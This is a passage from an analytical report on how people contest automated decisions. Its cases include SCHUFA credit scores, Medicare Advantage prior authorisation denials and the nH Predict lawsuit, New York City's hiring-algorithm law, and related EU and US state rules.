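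The new score uses 12 criteria. Each is worth a published number of points, and the total ranges from 100 to 999. PwC Legal's list of the criteria includes the age of a person's oldest credit card, the number of current accounts and the number of recent credit enquiries. SCHUFA calculates no score for someone with unresolved payment problems.

This substantial change to the system goes further than the CJEU required, because anyone, including people who never complained, can now check the sum.

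It is harder to say how much the lawsuits contributed to the redesign. SCHUFA's chief executive had begun work on transparency in 2022, so the ruling of December 2023 can't have started it. The litigation could have, since OQ had complained in 2018 and her case had reached the court in Luxembourg by October 2021. SCHUFA announced the new score in April 2025, only two months after the Dun & Bradstreet judgment, which is probably too soon for that judgment to have prompted the design. No court had told SCHUFA to use fewer criteria. The evidence is thin, but it is consistent with SCHUFA having its own reasons to simplify the score and the lawsuits making secrecy less attractive.

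The redesign also influenced the litigation. According to PPC Land, the Wiesbaden judges asked why SCHUFA needed to keep the old calculation secret from OQ when it had already promised full transparency for the new one, and they found no convincing reason.

The link between the rulings and German legislation is clearer. The Wiesbaden court seriously doubted whether existing law gave SCHUFA an exception to Article 22. The new Section 37a of the Federal Data Protection Act has provided a legal basis for scoring since November 2026, with conditions on transparency and on the data that bureaus may use. SCHUFA can therefore keep scoring people automatically, but the ruling changed the terms on which it does so.

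### People whose rating fell

The new score soon drew complaints too. vzbv analysed cases that local consumer advice centres had recorded between March and May 2026. Several people said their rating had dropped when SCHUFA changed systems, although their finances had not changed. One man with more than €300,000 in available funds and no debts scored 695. A 22-year-old objected that the score penalised him for having a short credit history, which is normal at his age. Others believed they had lost points for moving house or switching to a cheaper provider.

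Some of them had tried to object. One person wrote to SCHUFA asking for information and a correction, and had received no reply about a month later. Another disputed SCHUFA's record of how long he had lived at his address, and SCHUFA offered to correct it only if he paid for an official certificate of residence. A third asked for a review and was told that the score was correct and could not be changed.

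These cases don't show how common such problems are, as vzbv points out. Advice centres recorded them because they were striking, and people whose rating rose had little reason to get in touch. SCHUFA says that the old and new scores are not directly comparable, so a fall from "outstanding" to "good" may partly reflect a new scale. The complaints that vzbv quotes are mainly about the ratings themselves rather than refusals of credit, which would be more worrying.

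They do show where a transparent score helps and where it doesn't. The man with the disputed address can see which entry to challenge, even if the correction costs him money. The score leaves out the other man's €300,000, because none of the criteria that PwC Legal lists measures savings. A perfect explanation would only show him that SCHUFA had applied its own rules correctly.

### Does an explanation help people win?

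Stewart's 168 cases offer a rough test. They date from 2012 to 2025, range from credit and housing to criminal justice, and come from 19 countries, though most are American. Stewart identified access to evidence as the main obstacle in 126 of them (75%). Opacity, where people did not know why the decision was made, was the main obstacle in only 7%.

Stewart also graded the explanations that organisations gave:

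| Quality of explanation | Won, with some access to evidence | Won, without access |
| --- | --- | --- |
| High (specific factors with weights or thresholds) | 34 of 36 | 0 of 4 |
| Partial (factors only) | 34 of 37 | 1 of 5 |
| None | 33 of 35 | 0 of 4 |

Good explanations made no visible difference in either column. The right-hand column has only 13 cases, though, and that doesn't quite match Stewart's main results table, which lists 11 resolved cases without access.

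The comparison between 75% and 7% is weaker than it looks. People who don't know why a system rejected them, or that a system was involved, seldom sue, so opacity keeps cases out of the sample, as Stewart acknowledges. Claimants also obtained at least some evidence in 140 of the 168 cases, so most of those who faced an evidence barrier must have at least partly overcome it.

The SCHUFA cases nevertheless fit Stewart's argument fairly well. OQ had evidence from TeamBank about how it used her score, and she won. The claimants in Munich and Nuremberg lost because they lacked similar evidence, and a better explanation of SCHUFA's formula would not have provided it. An explanation can still help people see what evidence to look for, but a study of cases that have already reached a court or regulator will tend to miss this benefit.

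Perhaps few people use these rights. Stewart estimates that there are about 8 million disputes over American credit reports a year among 200 million consumers, or 4%. For requests for personal data under the GDPR, the estimate is 2 to 5 per 1,000 people a year. The paper gives no source for either figure, and there is no comparable count of people who dispute a SCHUFA score.

### What the EU AI Act adds

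The EU's AI Act creates two further channels. Under Article 85, anyone with grounds to believe that someone has broken the Act can complain to a market surveillance authority, the national regulator that enforces it. Complainants don't have to be personally affected. The authority must take the complaint into account, but the article doesn't guarantee a ruling or a remedy.

Article 86 gives people a right to an explanation from the deployer, which in a credit case would usually be the bank. The bank must explain the AI system's role in the decision and the main elements of the decision itself. The right covers most of the "high-risk" uses listed in the Act, including credit scoring and the management of workers. It applies when the decision has legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights.

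Unlike Article 22 of the GDPR, Article 86 of the AI Act does not require the decision to be solely automated. Its right to an explanation might have helped the Uber driver who lost his case in Amsterdam because Uber had interviewed him, and it might help a loan applicant who needs to know how heavily the bank relied on a score. Article 86 applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide the explanation.

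Both articles were due to apply from 2 August 2026. An amending law passed in 2026 postponed the rules for stand-alone high-risk systems, such as credit scoring, to 2 December 2027. The duty to tell people that a high-risk system is involved in a decision about them also moved to that date. Article 86 is in a different chapter and so seems to have kept its original date. However, it covers only high-risk systems, and the rules that classify systems as high-risk were among those postponed. The likely result is that the right formally exists but few people, if any, can rely on it before December 2027.

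People can already complain under Article 85, for example about practices the Act bans outright. But a complaint about a credit score would have little legal basis until the high-risk rules apply. Even then, SCHUFA could argue that a published table of 12 criteria is too simple to count as an AI system under the Act.

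## Medicare Advantage: insurance denials that are rarely appealed and often overturned

American insurers that run private Medicare plans must report to the government how many treatment requests they refuse, how many of those refusals patients or doctors appeal, and the results. Uber and SCHUFA don't have to publish how many people contest their decisions. Few systems for contesting decisions have statistics as good as Medicare's, but it is easy to misread what they imply about errors.

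Medicare is public health insurance for Americans aged 65 and over and some younger disabled people. They can choose traditional Medicare, which the government runs, or Medicare Advantage, in which the government pays a private insurer to cover them. Medicare Advantage had about 33 million members in 2024.

### Prior authorisation and the levels of appeal

Prior authorisation is an insurer's approval of a treatment before the patient receives it. A doctor or hospital sends a request with supporting records, and the insurer decides whether the treatment is medically necessary. KFF, a health policy research organisation, reports in *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026) that 99% of Medicare Advantage members need it for some services, most often expensive ones such as hospital stays and chemotherapy. Traditional Medicare requires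 it for far fewer services, although in January 2026 the government began testing AI-assisted prior authorisation there in six states.

Insurers use software to review requests and to predict how long a patient will need care. They report totals for each government contract, so the published figures do not separate denials that a model recommended from those that a doctor reached unaided. A bill in Congress, the Improving Seniors' Timely Access to Care Act, would make plans report how many requests they denied with the help of technology such as AI.

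A patient who disagrees with a denial can go through up to five levels of appeal:

1. The insurer reconsiders its own decision.
2. If the insurer upholds the denial, it must send the case to an independent reviewer, even if the patient does not ask.
3. An administrative law judge can hear the case if enough money is at stake.
4. The Medicare Appeals Council can review the judge's ruling.
5. A federal court can hear the case, again subject to a minimum sum.

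Patients already in a nursing facility can appeal faster. They must receive a Notice of Medicare Non-Coverage before the insurer stops paying, and then have until noon on the day before coverage ends to request a review by an outside organisation. KFF's figures cover only the first of the five appeal levels, so they exclude these fast reviews, which matter most in the lawsuit over UnitedHealth's software.

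### What the 2024 figures add up to

| 2024 | Share | Number |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Requests decided | | 52.8 million |
| Denied, wholly or partly | 7.7% of requests | 4.1 million |
| Appealed to the insurer | 11.5% of denials | about 470,000 |
| Reversed, wholly or partly | 80.7% of appeals | about 380,000 |

Insurers therefore reversed about 9% of all their denials. They upheld about 90,000 on appeal, and nobody appealed the other 3.6 million.

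The 80.7% overturn rate may not hold for the 3.6 million denials that were never appealed, because doctors presumably put their effort into the appeals they expect to win. If it did hold, insurers wrongly refused nearly 3 million more requests. Assuming the reviewers were always right, the share of all denials that were wrong is 0.093 + 0.885q, where q is the share of unappealed denials that were wrong. That total is 18% if q is 10%, and 80.7% if q is 80.7%. The appeals data are compatible with any total from 9% to 98%.

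KFF points out that a reversal may mean either that the insurer should have approved the request in the first place, or that the doctor's office left out a document and supplied it later. In both cases, the patient was entitled to the treatment and may have waited for it. A better decision rule would address the first problem, and a better request form the second.

An audit could settle the matter by having independent clinicians take a random sample of unappealed denials, obtain the full medical records and decide each case without knowing the insurer's reasons. A sample of 1,000 would estimate q to within about three percentage points. If the auditors also recorded the type of treatment, the reason for each error and whether software had recommended the denial, they could compare algorithmic denials with human ones. They would need a sample of approvals too, since a tool that denies more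 requests may also catch more unnecessary treatment.

In 2022, the inspector general of the US Department of Health and Human Services published a small audit of 250 prior authorisation denials by 15 large insurers from one week in June 2019. It estimated that 13% of such denials had met Medicare's coverage rules. By KFF's figures, only about 6% of denials in 2019 were reversed on appeal. Appeals therefore probably missed many wrong denials, but the share of all denials that were wrong was far below the roughly 80% of appealed denials that are overturned. If the 13% rate still held in 2024, about 530,000 denials that year would have been wrong. That figure is very uncertain because the audit's sample was small and insurers have changed their methods since 2019.

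### The 2025 figures

A 2024 federal rule required insurers to post their approval, denial and appeal rates online for the first time in March 2026. The rule covers Medicare Advantage, Medicaid managed care (in which private insurers cover people on low incomes) and the federally run marketplace (HealthCare.gov), where people buy their own insurance. KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (2026) collected the figures from the largest insurers. In 2025, these insurers overturned 67% of appealed denials in Medicare Advantage, 47% in Medicaid managed care and 43% in the marketplace.

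The fall from 80.7% to 67% in Medicare Advantage does not show that insurers became stricter on appeal or more accurate at the start. The two series differ in several ways:

- The 2024 figure covers every Medicare Advantage insurer. The 2025 figure covers six, with 69% of members.
- The 2025 appeal rates leave out urgent requests, because insurers did not have to report those appeals.
- The 2024 figure counts only appeals to the insurer. Federal instructions for the new reports tell insurers to combine all levels of appeal, but that clarification seems to date from early 2026, so they may not all have followed it.
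- Most insurers published percentages without the underlying numbers, so KFF weighted each insurer by its members and not by its appeals.

Weighting the average by members could matter a lot, because it gives Centene less influence than weighting by denials would. In 2024 Centene issued nearly three times as many denials per member as UnitedHealth and reversed 95.5% of those that people appealed, the highest rate of any insurer.

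Comparing the three markets can also mislead, because their members differ in age and health and only Medicare Advantage automatically sends upheld denials to an independent reviewer. The inspector general has suggested that this encourages Medicare Advantage insurers to review first appeals more carefully. If so, part of the gap between 67% and 43% reflects more careful review of appeals in Medicare Advantage rather than worse initial decisions.

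### Who appeals, and why most people don't

Surveys offer some clues about why people don't appeal denials. In KFF's polling, a quarter of insured adults had difficulty understanding particular terms their insurer used, and nearly seven in ten called prior authorisation a burden, but the polls did not ask why people had let a denial stand. A 2023 survey of insured working-age adults by the Commonwealth Fund, a health research foundation, asked a similar question about billing errors. The most common reason people gave for not challenging one was that they did not know they had the right to, especially among the young and those on low incomes. Medicare members are mostly older, and a billing error is different from a refused treatment, but not knowing about the right is a plausible reason in both cases.

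The appeal rate also seems to depend on the insurer. In 2024 patients and doctors appealed 1.6% of denials by Kaiser and 19.9% of those by CVS, a twelvefold difference that patients' personalities can't explain. Kaiser generally runs its own hospitals and works with an affiliated group of doctors, who may have ways to resolve disagreements without an appeal.

The Medicare figures don't show which patients appeal, but there is much better data on who appeals property taxes. In Cook County, Illinois, which includes Chicago, the assessor estimates each home's value, and the owner's tax bill depends on it. Until 2018 the county used simple regressions and undocumented manual adjustments, which overvalued cheap homes relative to expensive ones. It then developed a machine-learning model with more detailed location data, and first used it in Chicago in 2021. In *Fairness Drift*, Liu (2026) studied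 how the reform affected this unfairness and whether appeals reversed the effect.

Owners of expensive homes made more use of appeals and got more out of them. On average, owners appealed 13% of assessments, and half of those appeals ended in a lower value. Compared with a similar type of home in the same township, one with an assessment 2.7 times as high was:

- 6.5 percentage points more likely to be the subject of an appeal
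- 23 points more likely to end up with a lower value if the owner appealed
- likely to get a reduction about 3 points larger, where the average was 4.6%.

Owners in neighbourhoods with more Black and Hispanic residents appealed less often and were less likely to hire a professional. Those who did appeal won somewhat larger reductions, perhaps because they appealed only when the overvaluation was obvious. Liu also cites research by Nathan, Perez-Truglia and Zentner in which lower-income and Hispanic owners appealed least.

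Owners of expensive homes did not win back through appeals what they had lost under the new model. Liu measured unfairness by how steeply the ratio of assessed value to sale price fell as prices rose. In 2020 this slope was −0.43 in Chicago, so a home that sold for 2.7 times as much as another in the same township had a ratio about 35% lower. The reform raised the slope by 0.216, removing about half of the unfairness. The gain was 0.219 after appeals to the assessor and 0.216 after appeals to the county's Board of Review, which sets the final value.

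Appeals changed so little because they lowered values by an average of only 1.2% across all homes sold, while the reform cut the assessment of a $200,000 home by about 19% relative to one worth $543,000. The exact size of the gain is uncertain, since the study compares only three parts of the county, and the same model produced no clear improvement in the suburbs.

The appeals process had existed under the old system and had not corrected the bias against cheap homes. The reform followed a *Chicago Tribune* investigation in 2017 and the arrival of a new assessor in 2018. The stakes of not appealing are higher in health insurance, because a patient can lose the whole treatment, while a homeowner might overpay by a few per cent.

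### The lawsuit over nH Predict

The best-known dispute about an algorithm in Medicare Advantage concerns nH Predict, a tool from UnitedHealth's subsidiary naviHealth. It compares a patient with a database of about six million others to predict how many days of care the patient will need after leaving hospital.

Gene Lokken, a 91-year-old man from Wisconsin, broke his leg and ankle in 2022. *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New. Here's Where It Actually Stands* (Potter, 2026) recounts that UnitedHealth stopped paying for his rehabilitation after about 19 days, and that his family paid for nearly a year of care until he died. His estate and other families sued in November 2023, alleging that the company had used the nH Predict tool to override doctors. Potter is a prominent critic of the insurance industry, but the article is careful about the lawsuit's most quoted claim, that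 the tool has a "90% error rate". That number is the alleged share of appealed denials that were reversed. The complaint also alleges that only about 0.2% of patients appealed. On those figures, 20 out of 10,000 refused patients would appeal and 18 would win, which is almost no evidence of how many of the other 9,980 denials were wrong.

Potter also describes internal naviHealth documents that set a 2023 target of keeping rehabilitation stays within 1% of the predicted number of days, with possible discipline for staff who missed it. If that is right, the target is stronger evidence than the reversal rate, because it concerns how much freedom staff had to depart from the prediction.

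UnitedHealth denies that the tool makes coverage decisions. Becker's *Judge denies UnitedHealth's bid to limit discovery in AI coverage denial case*, a trade press report, quotes a spokesperson for Optum, the UnitedHealth division that includes naviHealth, as saying that the tool was "used as a guide" to tell families and caregivers what help a patient may need. The court has to find out whether the people formally in charge really made the decisions, which was also the question about Uber's reviewers in Krakow.

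The families have no equivalent of Article 22, so they rely on their insurance documents, which stated that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would make decisions about claims. The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026) explains that federal Medicare law displaced several of the families' state-law claims, but that the claims for breach of contract and of the duty of good faith survived. A company can therefore be liable for using an algorithm if it promised that people would decide, though the families might have had no case if the promise had been worded differently.

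The March 2026 order also required UnitedHealth to produce documents on what nH Predict was for, whether its designers meant it to replace doctors' judgement, how much money the company expected to save, and how it evaluated the staff who recommended care. UnitedHealth must also disclose what its internal AI Review Board did about the tool. It does not have to produce the source code, data or rules, because the judge was not persuaded that they were relevant to the claim that UnitedHealth broke a promise.

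The order cites an October 2024 Senate investigation, which found that UnitedHealth's denial rate for care after a hospital stay more than doubled after it began using naviHealth and nH Predict in 2019. That fits the families' account but doesn't prove it, because UnitedHealth changed who handled the claims as well as the software. This care also includes stays in rehabilitation hospitals and long-term acute care hospitals. The judge accepted that naviHealth does not use nH Predict for those stays, so the tool can't account for any increase in denials there.

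Three years after the families sued, no court has decided whether nH Predict denied anyone care. In May 2026 the court's *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026) gave the families until 31 December to ask to represent other patients in a class action, and set December 2027 as the earliest date for a trial. Those dates may slip, because in September the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Scheduling Order* (2026) gave the families another month to name their experts and required both sides to propose new dates for the later steps.

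UnitedHealth Group asked in its *Defendants’ Motion to Amend* (2026) to add a defence based on the "filed rate" doctrine, and the same judge allowed it. Under this doctrine, courts generally refuse to award damages that would in effect change a price filed with a regulator. If the defence succeeds, the families could lose without the court examining how UnitedHealth used the tool.

### Rules on algorithms in coverage decisions

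Federal rules let Medicare Advantage insurers use algorithms but restrict how they use the output. Under a rule that took effect in June 2023 and applied to coverage from 2024, insurers must follow the same coverage criteria as traditional Medicare, and may use prior authorisation only to confirm a diagnosis or check that a treatment is medically necessary. A physician or another clinician with suitable expertise must review any denial made on medical grounds before the insurer issues it.

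In February 2024 the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the agency in charge of Medicare, explained what this means for software. An insurer may use an algorithm to help predict how long a patient will stay in a facility, but the prediction alone can't justify ending coverage. The decision has to rest on the patient's own condition and records. The families accuse UnitedHealth of ignoring almost exactly this requirement. Their lawsuit can't have caused the 2023 rule, which took effect five months before they sued. The lawsuit and the news reports about nH Predict, which began in March 2023, may each have influenced the 2024 guidance.

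Several states have gone further. California's Physicians Make Decisions Act, in force since January 2025, forbids insurers to let an AI tool deny care as medically unnecessary. Only a physician or another qualified clinician may do so. Arizona, Maryland, Nebraska and Texas passed related laws in 2025. These laws mostly help people with state-regulated insurance, because federal law overrides most state regulation of Medicare Advantage plans. AGG's *UnitedHealthcare Must Face State Law Claims in Class Action Suit*, a law firm's note on the Minnesota case, suggests that some state claims can survive if they neither concern the same matters as the federal standards nor interfere with them. A state law about who may deny care seems likely to fail that test.

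All these rules work only if the clinician does more than approve the software's answer. A separate lawsuit against Cigna alleges that its doctors used a system called PxDx to deny claims in batches, about one per second. If that is true, a doctor formally made every decision, so a law that only requires a doctor's decision would not have prevented the denials.

### What the reversals changed

There is little sign that insurers learned from losing appeals. If they had stopped refusing the kinds of request they later granted, the reversal rate should have fallen, unless patients and doctors had also become more selective about what to appeal. The rate stayed above 80% in every year from 2019 to 2024, while the share of denials appealed rose from 7.5% to 11.5%. Insurers denied 7.4% of requests in 2022, 6.4% in 2023 and 7.7% in 2024, the first year under the new coverage criteria. The number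 of denials grew by more than a quarter in 2024, although requests grew by only 6%. The mix of treatments may have changed, so these figures don't isolate the effect of the criteria, but they offer little evidence that the criteria worked.

Insurers also have little incentive to change. A reversed denial costs them roughly what an approval would have cost, plus some paperwork, and they save money whenever a patient gives up. Some members of Congress have proposed penalising insurers whose denials are overturned too often. The idea is sensible, but an insurer could lower its reversal rate by upholding more denials, so a penalty would work best alongside independent review or random audits.

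Some insurers have voluntarily cut back on prior authorisation. UnitedHealth reduced the number of services that need it and exempted doctors with a good record of compliance. KFF notes that these changes coincided with closer attention from regulators, so it is difficult to attribute them to appeals.

Massachusetts offers a clearer example of data leading to a system change. In 2025 the state made private insurers submit detailed figures for each type of service, including the number of prior authorisation requests. According to KFF, it then banned prior authorisation for a range of in-network services, including physical therapy and scans for cancer patients. Some of these services were among the most requested, and insurers had approved nearly all of the requests. The state identified them from figures that covered every request, including the great majority that no one had reason to appeal.

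## New York City's hiring-algorithm law and its complaint line

Unlike Medicare Advantage patients, who know when an insurer has refused a treatment and can appeal, rejected job applicants may never learn that software scored them. They often get a short email without reasons, or no reply. New York City passed Local Law 144 in 2021 to make hiring software more visible. The law, which the city has enforced since July 2023, requires employers to commission a yearly bias audit of certain hiring tools, publish a summary and tell applicants about the tools. The Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) enforces the law and relies mainly on complaints to find violations, but it received two complaints in the first two years.

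### Which tools the law covers

New York City's *Local Law 144 of 2021* applies to "automated employment decision tools", which are programs that use machine learning, statistics or similar techniques to give candidates a score, ranking, category or recommendation. The law covers screening as well as final decisions, so a tool that only chooses whom to interview can count. But rules from the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) narrow the definition.

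The law covers a tool only if a computer chose, at least in part, which facts the tool uses and how much weight to give them. A filter that a manager set to reject everyone without a driving licence would presumably fall outside the law. The tool must also "substantially assist or replace" human judgement. Under the rules, this means the employer relies on the output alone, gives it more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. An employer that gives a candidate's score and a recruiter's opinion equal weight therefore doesn't need an audit, even if it rarely hires anyone with a low score.

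Employers decide for themselves whether the law covers their tool. A New York employer that considers its tool exempt can post nothing, whereas Uber had to convince a court that its reviewers played a real part in decisions.

### What the bias audit measures

An independent auditor compares results by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by combinations of the two. For a tool that selects candidates, the main figure is the impact ratio:

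impact ratio = selection rate of a group ÷ selection rate of the most selected group

In the city's worked example, a tool selects 412 of 797 white applicants (52%) and 170 of 390 Black applicants (44%), so the impact ratio for Black applicants is 0.84. If the tool produces scores, the auditor replaces the selection rate with the share of each group that scores above the overall median.

The ratios are unstable for small groups. In the same example, the tool selects seven of the 17 Native American women, for a ratio of 0.79 relative to white men. Selecting one more would raise the ratio to 0.90.

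The required figures also don't show how well a tool judges candidates. Even a tool that picked people at random from a large pool would have ratios close to 1. The audit doesn't have to cover age or disability. This law also doesn't stop an employer from using a tool with poor ratios. According to DCWP's FAQ, *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), it "does not require any specific actions based on the results". Other laws against discrimination still apply.

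### Notice without an appeal

Employers must notify candidates who live in the city at least 10 business days before using a tool on them, and must say which qualifications and characteristics it will assess. A general notice in the jobs section of the employer's website is enough. Once that notice has been up for 10 business days, DCWP lets the employer use the tool on applicants for any position, including newly advertised ones.

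Candidates can write to ask what type of data the tool uses, where it comes from and how long the employer keeps it. The law does not give them a right to see their score or learn why they were rejected.

The notice must also let candidates request an alternative selection process or an accommodation, but the law doesn't oblige the employer to agree. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) overstates this as a right to "opt out".

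Local Law 144 gives rejected applicants no appeal or human review, whereas European law gives people a right to contest an automated decision. DCWP's complaint page, *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)*, lists three employer failures that people can report: not making sure the audit was done, not posting a summary, and not giving the required notices. An applicant cannot report that the tool misjudged her. If she suspects discrimination, DCWP will refer her to the city's Commission on Human Rights, and she keeps any right she had to sue.

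### The comptroller's audit

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a review of DCWP's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025. Hoodline's *Queens Council Member Pushes AI Watchdog To Stop Algorithms* (2026) reports the figure of two complaints from that review. Columbia News Service's *City’s Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024) reports that there had been none as of September 2024.

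New Yorkers can complain online or through 311, the city's general helpline. The comptroller's staff tested the helpline with 12 calls, according to RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026), a page on a compliance website. Three calls reached the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP), eight went to the state labour department, and one caller was told to complain to the employer. DLA Piper also reports that 75% of the calls never reached DCWP.

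The helpline's failures can't be the main reason there were so few complaints. If it lost three-quarters of real complaints too, the two that arrived would imply about eight attempts in two years. Twelve calls are a small sample, so the true loss rate could be higher, but even a helpline that lost 19 in 20 complaints would imply only about 40 attempts.

DCWP itself reviewed the published bias audits of 32 companies and found one problem. The comptroller's staff reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations. Timko and Schmidt, in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, say these concerned the quality of the audits, the auditors' independence, the data and methods, and public posting. Timko and Schmidt write for a firm that sells such audits and would benefit from stricter enforcement, but their account is the most detailed.

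The 17 findings were potential violations, and one company could account for several, so fewer than 17 of the 32 companies may have broken the law. But the sample probably overstates how well employers comply. Researchers at Cornell University and the American Civil Liberties Union had identified these companies from their published audits, so the review missed employers that ignored the law completely.

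DCWP agreed to adopt ten of the comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It promised clearer filing instructions, better tracking of complaints and closer checks of bias audits. It also said it saw no evidence of widespread violations, and that limited resources justified relying mainly on complaints. But it declined to study why there were so few complaints, to set up a process for finding violations without them, or to fully investigate the potential violations the comptroller had found. These refusals are hard to defend, because a lack of complaints is poor evidence of compliance when the department doesn't know why people aren't complaining.

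Stewart counts the comptroller's audit among the successful legal challenges, but the audit produced a finding about the city's enforcement and did not reopen any applicant's rejection.

Enforcement may become tougher. *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026), a warning to clients from the law firm WilmerHale, reports that DCWP has a new commissioner, more staff and a new research division, and that the agency lists algorithmic decision-making among its priorities. In May 2026, City Council member Julie Won introduced a bill to create an AI office within DCWP with its own complaint portal. The portal would avoid the helpline's mistakes, but it would help only people who already suspect that an algorithm rejected them.

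### How many employers posted anything

For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 student investigators checked 391 employers for the documents the law requires and recorded what the search was like for a prospective applicant. They found bias audits from 18 employers (4.6%) and notices from 13 (3.3%).

An employer that posts nothing might not use a hiring tool, might use one it considers exempt, or might be violating the law, so these numbers don't show that 95% of employers were breaking the law. Neither applicants nor the city can tell from the employer's website which explanation applies, so the law is difficult to enforce from outside.

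A broader search also found few audits. Gutierrez and Metaxa (2025) tried to collect every audit made public under the law between July 2023 and early November 2024. They collected 116, and had great difficulty finding the documents and extracting information from them. Researchers from Cornell, the Data & Society Research Institute and Consumer Reports studied the law from the job seeker's side. They concluded that applicants can't be expected to find or use the notices and audits (Consumer Reports, *New Research*).

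### Why so few people complained

DCWP has declined to study the question, so the reasons have to be inferred from how the law works. The most important is probably that applicants don't know a tool was involved. They can report an employer for failing to give notice, but the notice is how they would have learned about the tool. DCWP also asks complainants for the tool's name and type, which an applicant who received no notice is unlikely to know.

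Even an applicant who discovers the tool can't easily tell whether the law applies to it. That depends on how much weight the employer gives the tool's output, which only the employer knows.

An applicant who complains also gets no money, no interview and no second look at the application. The employer may have to pay a penalty of up to $500 for a first violation and between $500 and $1,500 for each later one, with each day of unlawful use counted as a separate violation. A Medicare patient who wins an appeal gets the treatment, and so has a much stronger reason to file one.

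Another possibility is that employers stopped using the tools, so there was less to complain about. Columbia News Service reported that the law had led some New York employers to avoid them altogether, even without enforcement. If so, the law changed whether employers deployed these systems, and complaints played no part. It isn't clear how many employers did this, or whether their applicants were better off.

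Cunningham and Witt (2026) note in *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions* that structured reviews can often detect violations that individual complaints would miss. For example, DCWP could ask randomly chosen employers what software they use and how much weight they give the results. This would reach companies that post nothing, and it wouldn't depend on a rejected applicant guessing correctly.

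### Colorado and California

Colorado's 2024 AI Act went further than New York's law by including a right to appeal an adverse decision in areas such as employment. Nobody got to use that right, because the state postponed the act, then repealed and replaced it on 14 May 2026.

The Colorado General Assembly had already considered an amending bill that would have removed the right to appeal time-limited and competitive decisions. Hiring is often both, and the bill's sponsors had a point about the practical difficulty, since someone else may have the job by the time an employer has reviewed a rejection. An insurer, by contrast, can approve a treatment late without taking it away from another patient.

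SB 26-189, which replaces Colorado's 2024 AI law, applies to decisions made on or after 1 January 2027, so it does not cover an applicant rejected in December 2026. Constangy's *That was fast! Colorado repeals and replaces 2024 AI law* describes a narrower law focused on transparency, notice, record-keeping and human review. Particle News' *Colorado Narrows Its AI Law and Replaces 2024 Rules* adds that organisations must explain an adverse decision in plain language within 30 days, and that people can request a correction where this is commercially reasonable.

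On paper, Colorado's provisions are much more useful to an applicant than New York's notice, because the explanation and review come after the rejection. But applicants can't sue under them. According to Lowenstein Sandler's *Colorado’s AI Landscape*, only the state attorney general can enforce them, and must usually give the organisation 60 days to fix a violation first. Colorado could therefore end up relying on complaints to a public office, as New York does, although its applicants should at least know they have something to complain about.

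Skadden's *Colorado Repeals and Replaces Its AI Act* (2026) says the January date depends on the attorney general finishing the necessary rules in time, and Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) says a lawsuit by the AI company xAI could delay the law.

California's privacy regulator has adopted rules on automated decision-making technology that cover hiring. The state approved them in September 2025, and businesses must comply from 1 January 2027, according to *Counterfactual Bias Testing for Application Tracking System* (2026). The rules require businesses to give people notice before using the technology, access to information about how it reached a decision, and a right to opt out. A business can avoid the opt-out by offering an appeal to a human who can overturn the decision. Employers also don't have to offer an opt-out for tools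 that only assess a candidate's ability to do the job, if the tools work as intended and don't unlawfully discriminate. Many applicants may therefore get neither an opt-out nor an appeal.

Neither set of rules has taken effect yet, so there is no record of how many people use them. Other states have mostly chosen to require notice. Illinois has required employers to disclose their use of AI since January 2026, but by June it had postponed the detailed rules on how to do so. Connecticut's law, which takes effect in October 2027, also requires notice. Cunningham and Witt point out that earlier versions of the bill would have made employers give the core reasons for an adverse decision, and that legislators dropped this requirement.

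### The Workday lawsuit

Some applicants have gone to court instead. In 2023 Derek Mobley sued Workday, whose software many large employers use to process job applications. Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, said he had applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday's system without success, and alleged that its screening tools discriminated by race, age and disability. Workday denies this. The claim rests largely on disparate impact, the legal doctrine that a practice can be unlawful if it disadvantages a protected group, even unintentionally.

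On 16 May 2025 the federal court in Northern California granted preliminary certification of a collective action against Workday. The order, listed in *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* (2026), concerned the age discrimination claim and allowed other applicants aged 40 and over to be told about the case and join it. The court did not decide whether Workday's software had discriminated against anyone. In October 2026 the case was still testing whether a software vendor can be liable for discrimination, according to Mills (2026) in *AI Hiring Lawsuits Shaping Employment Law*.

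New York's law would have helped little with the age claim, since its audits cover only sex, race and ethnicity. It also requires each employer, not the vendor, to get an audit. Suing Workday lets applicants challenge one tool across many employers, and Stewart reports that the plaintiffs have obtained partial access to evidence about it. But the case has moved slowly, and more than three years after Mobley sued, the applicants had no ruling on whether the tools were biased.

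A second lawsuit, *Kistler v. Eightfold AI*, could give applicants something closer to an appeal. Mills describes it as a test of whether scores from hiring software fall under the Fair Credit Reporting Act, the federal law on credit reports and background checks. That law lets people see what a reporting company holds about them and dispute mistakes. If the plaintiffs win, applicants could be able to correct false information behind a score, but employers would still not have to reconsider them.

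## Robodebt and the 2020 exam grades: two government algorithms withdrawn

New York's complaint line for hiring software received two complaints in two years. An Australian tribunal ruled more than 400 times against a method of calculating welfare debts, but the government kept using the method until 2019. In England, the government dropped an algorithm for grading school-leavers four days after the results came out, before any court had ruled on it.

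Robodebt, as Australians called the debt scheme, relied on simple division, and the English grading model used conventional statistics and a published formula. Neither system used modern machine learning.

### How income averaging created false debts

People in Australia who work while on benefits report their earnings to Centrelink, the benefits agency, which pays them less for fortnights in which they earn more. Employers separately report pay totals to the tax office, often for a whole year.

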